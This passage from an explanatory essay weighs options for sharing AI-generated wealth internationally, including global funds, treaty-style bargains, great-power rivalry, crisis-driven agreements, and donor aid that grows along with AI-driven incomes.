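A global fund paid for by taxes would need the consent of the countries where AI companies are based, above all the United States. Americans make up about 4% of the world's population, so an equal payment to everyone in the world would send about 96 cents of every dollar abroad. A fund paid for by the companies would need a commitment from each of the main developers, or those that contributed would be at a disadvantage to those that didn't. Google's DeepMind Institute published the essay *The case for global benefit from AI* in 2026, but no leading developer is known to have committed to paying people worldwide. Recipient governments would also have to let the money reach their people, and some might prefer to spend it themselves.

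The United States might agree to share if it got something in return. *Sharing the AI Windfall* explores how a share of the money, or monitored access to private models, could persuade other states to sign agreements on governing AI. The nuclear non-proliferation treaty of 1968 rests on a similar bargain, in which countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to build them in exchange for help with civilian nuclear power. Such a bargain gives donors a lasting reason to pay, which aid has mostly lacked. But it would favour countries that could otherwise cause trouble, and a poor country with no data centres has little to offer.

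Competition between the United States and China could also make both more generous. But judging by the Cold War and Ukraine, rivals give most to the countries they want on their side, which aren't usually the poorest. UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned at an AI conference in Shanghai that the technology could widen global inequality unless countries cooperate, according to Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026). Sharing powerful models also has dangers, and *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* acknowledges that some forms of sharing could raise security concerns.

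Yelizarova expects agreement to come from a crisis, if it comes at all. In 1944, after the Depression and during a world war, 44 countries met at Bretton Woods and founded the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. It is sensible to have a plan ready for such a moment, but those institutions mainly lend, and the countries that put in the most money have the most votes. In 2026, when a crisis in the Middle East drove up food and fuel prices, none of the donors that answered an OECD survey reported new measures to help poorer countries with the economic damage.

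The least ambitious option on GovAI's list is for donors to increase aid as AI makes them richer, which requires no new institution or treaty. If their incomes doubled and they kept giving 0.26% of their income, aid would rise to about $350 billion a year. If that share halved as their incomes doubled, aid would stay at its 2025 level of $174 billion.
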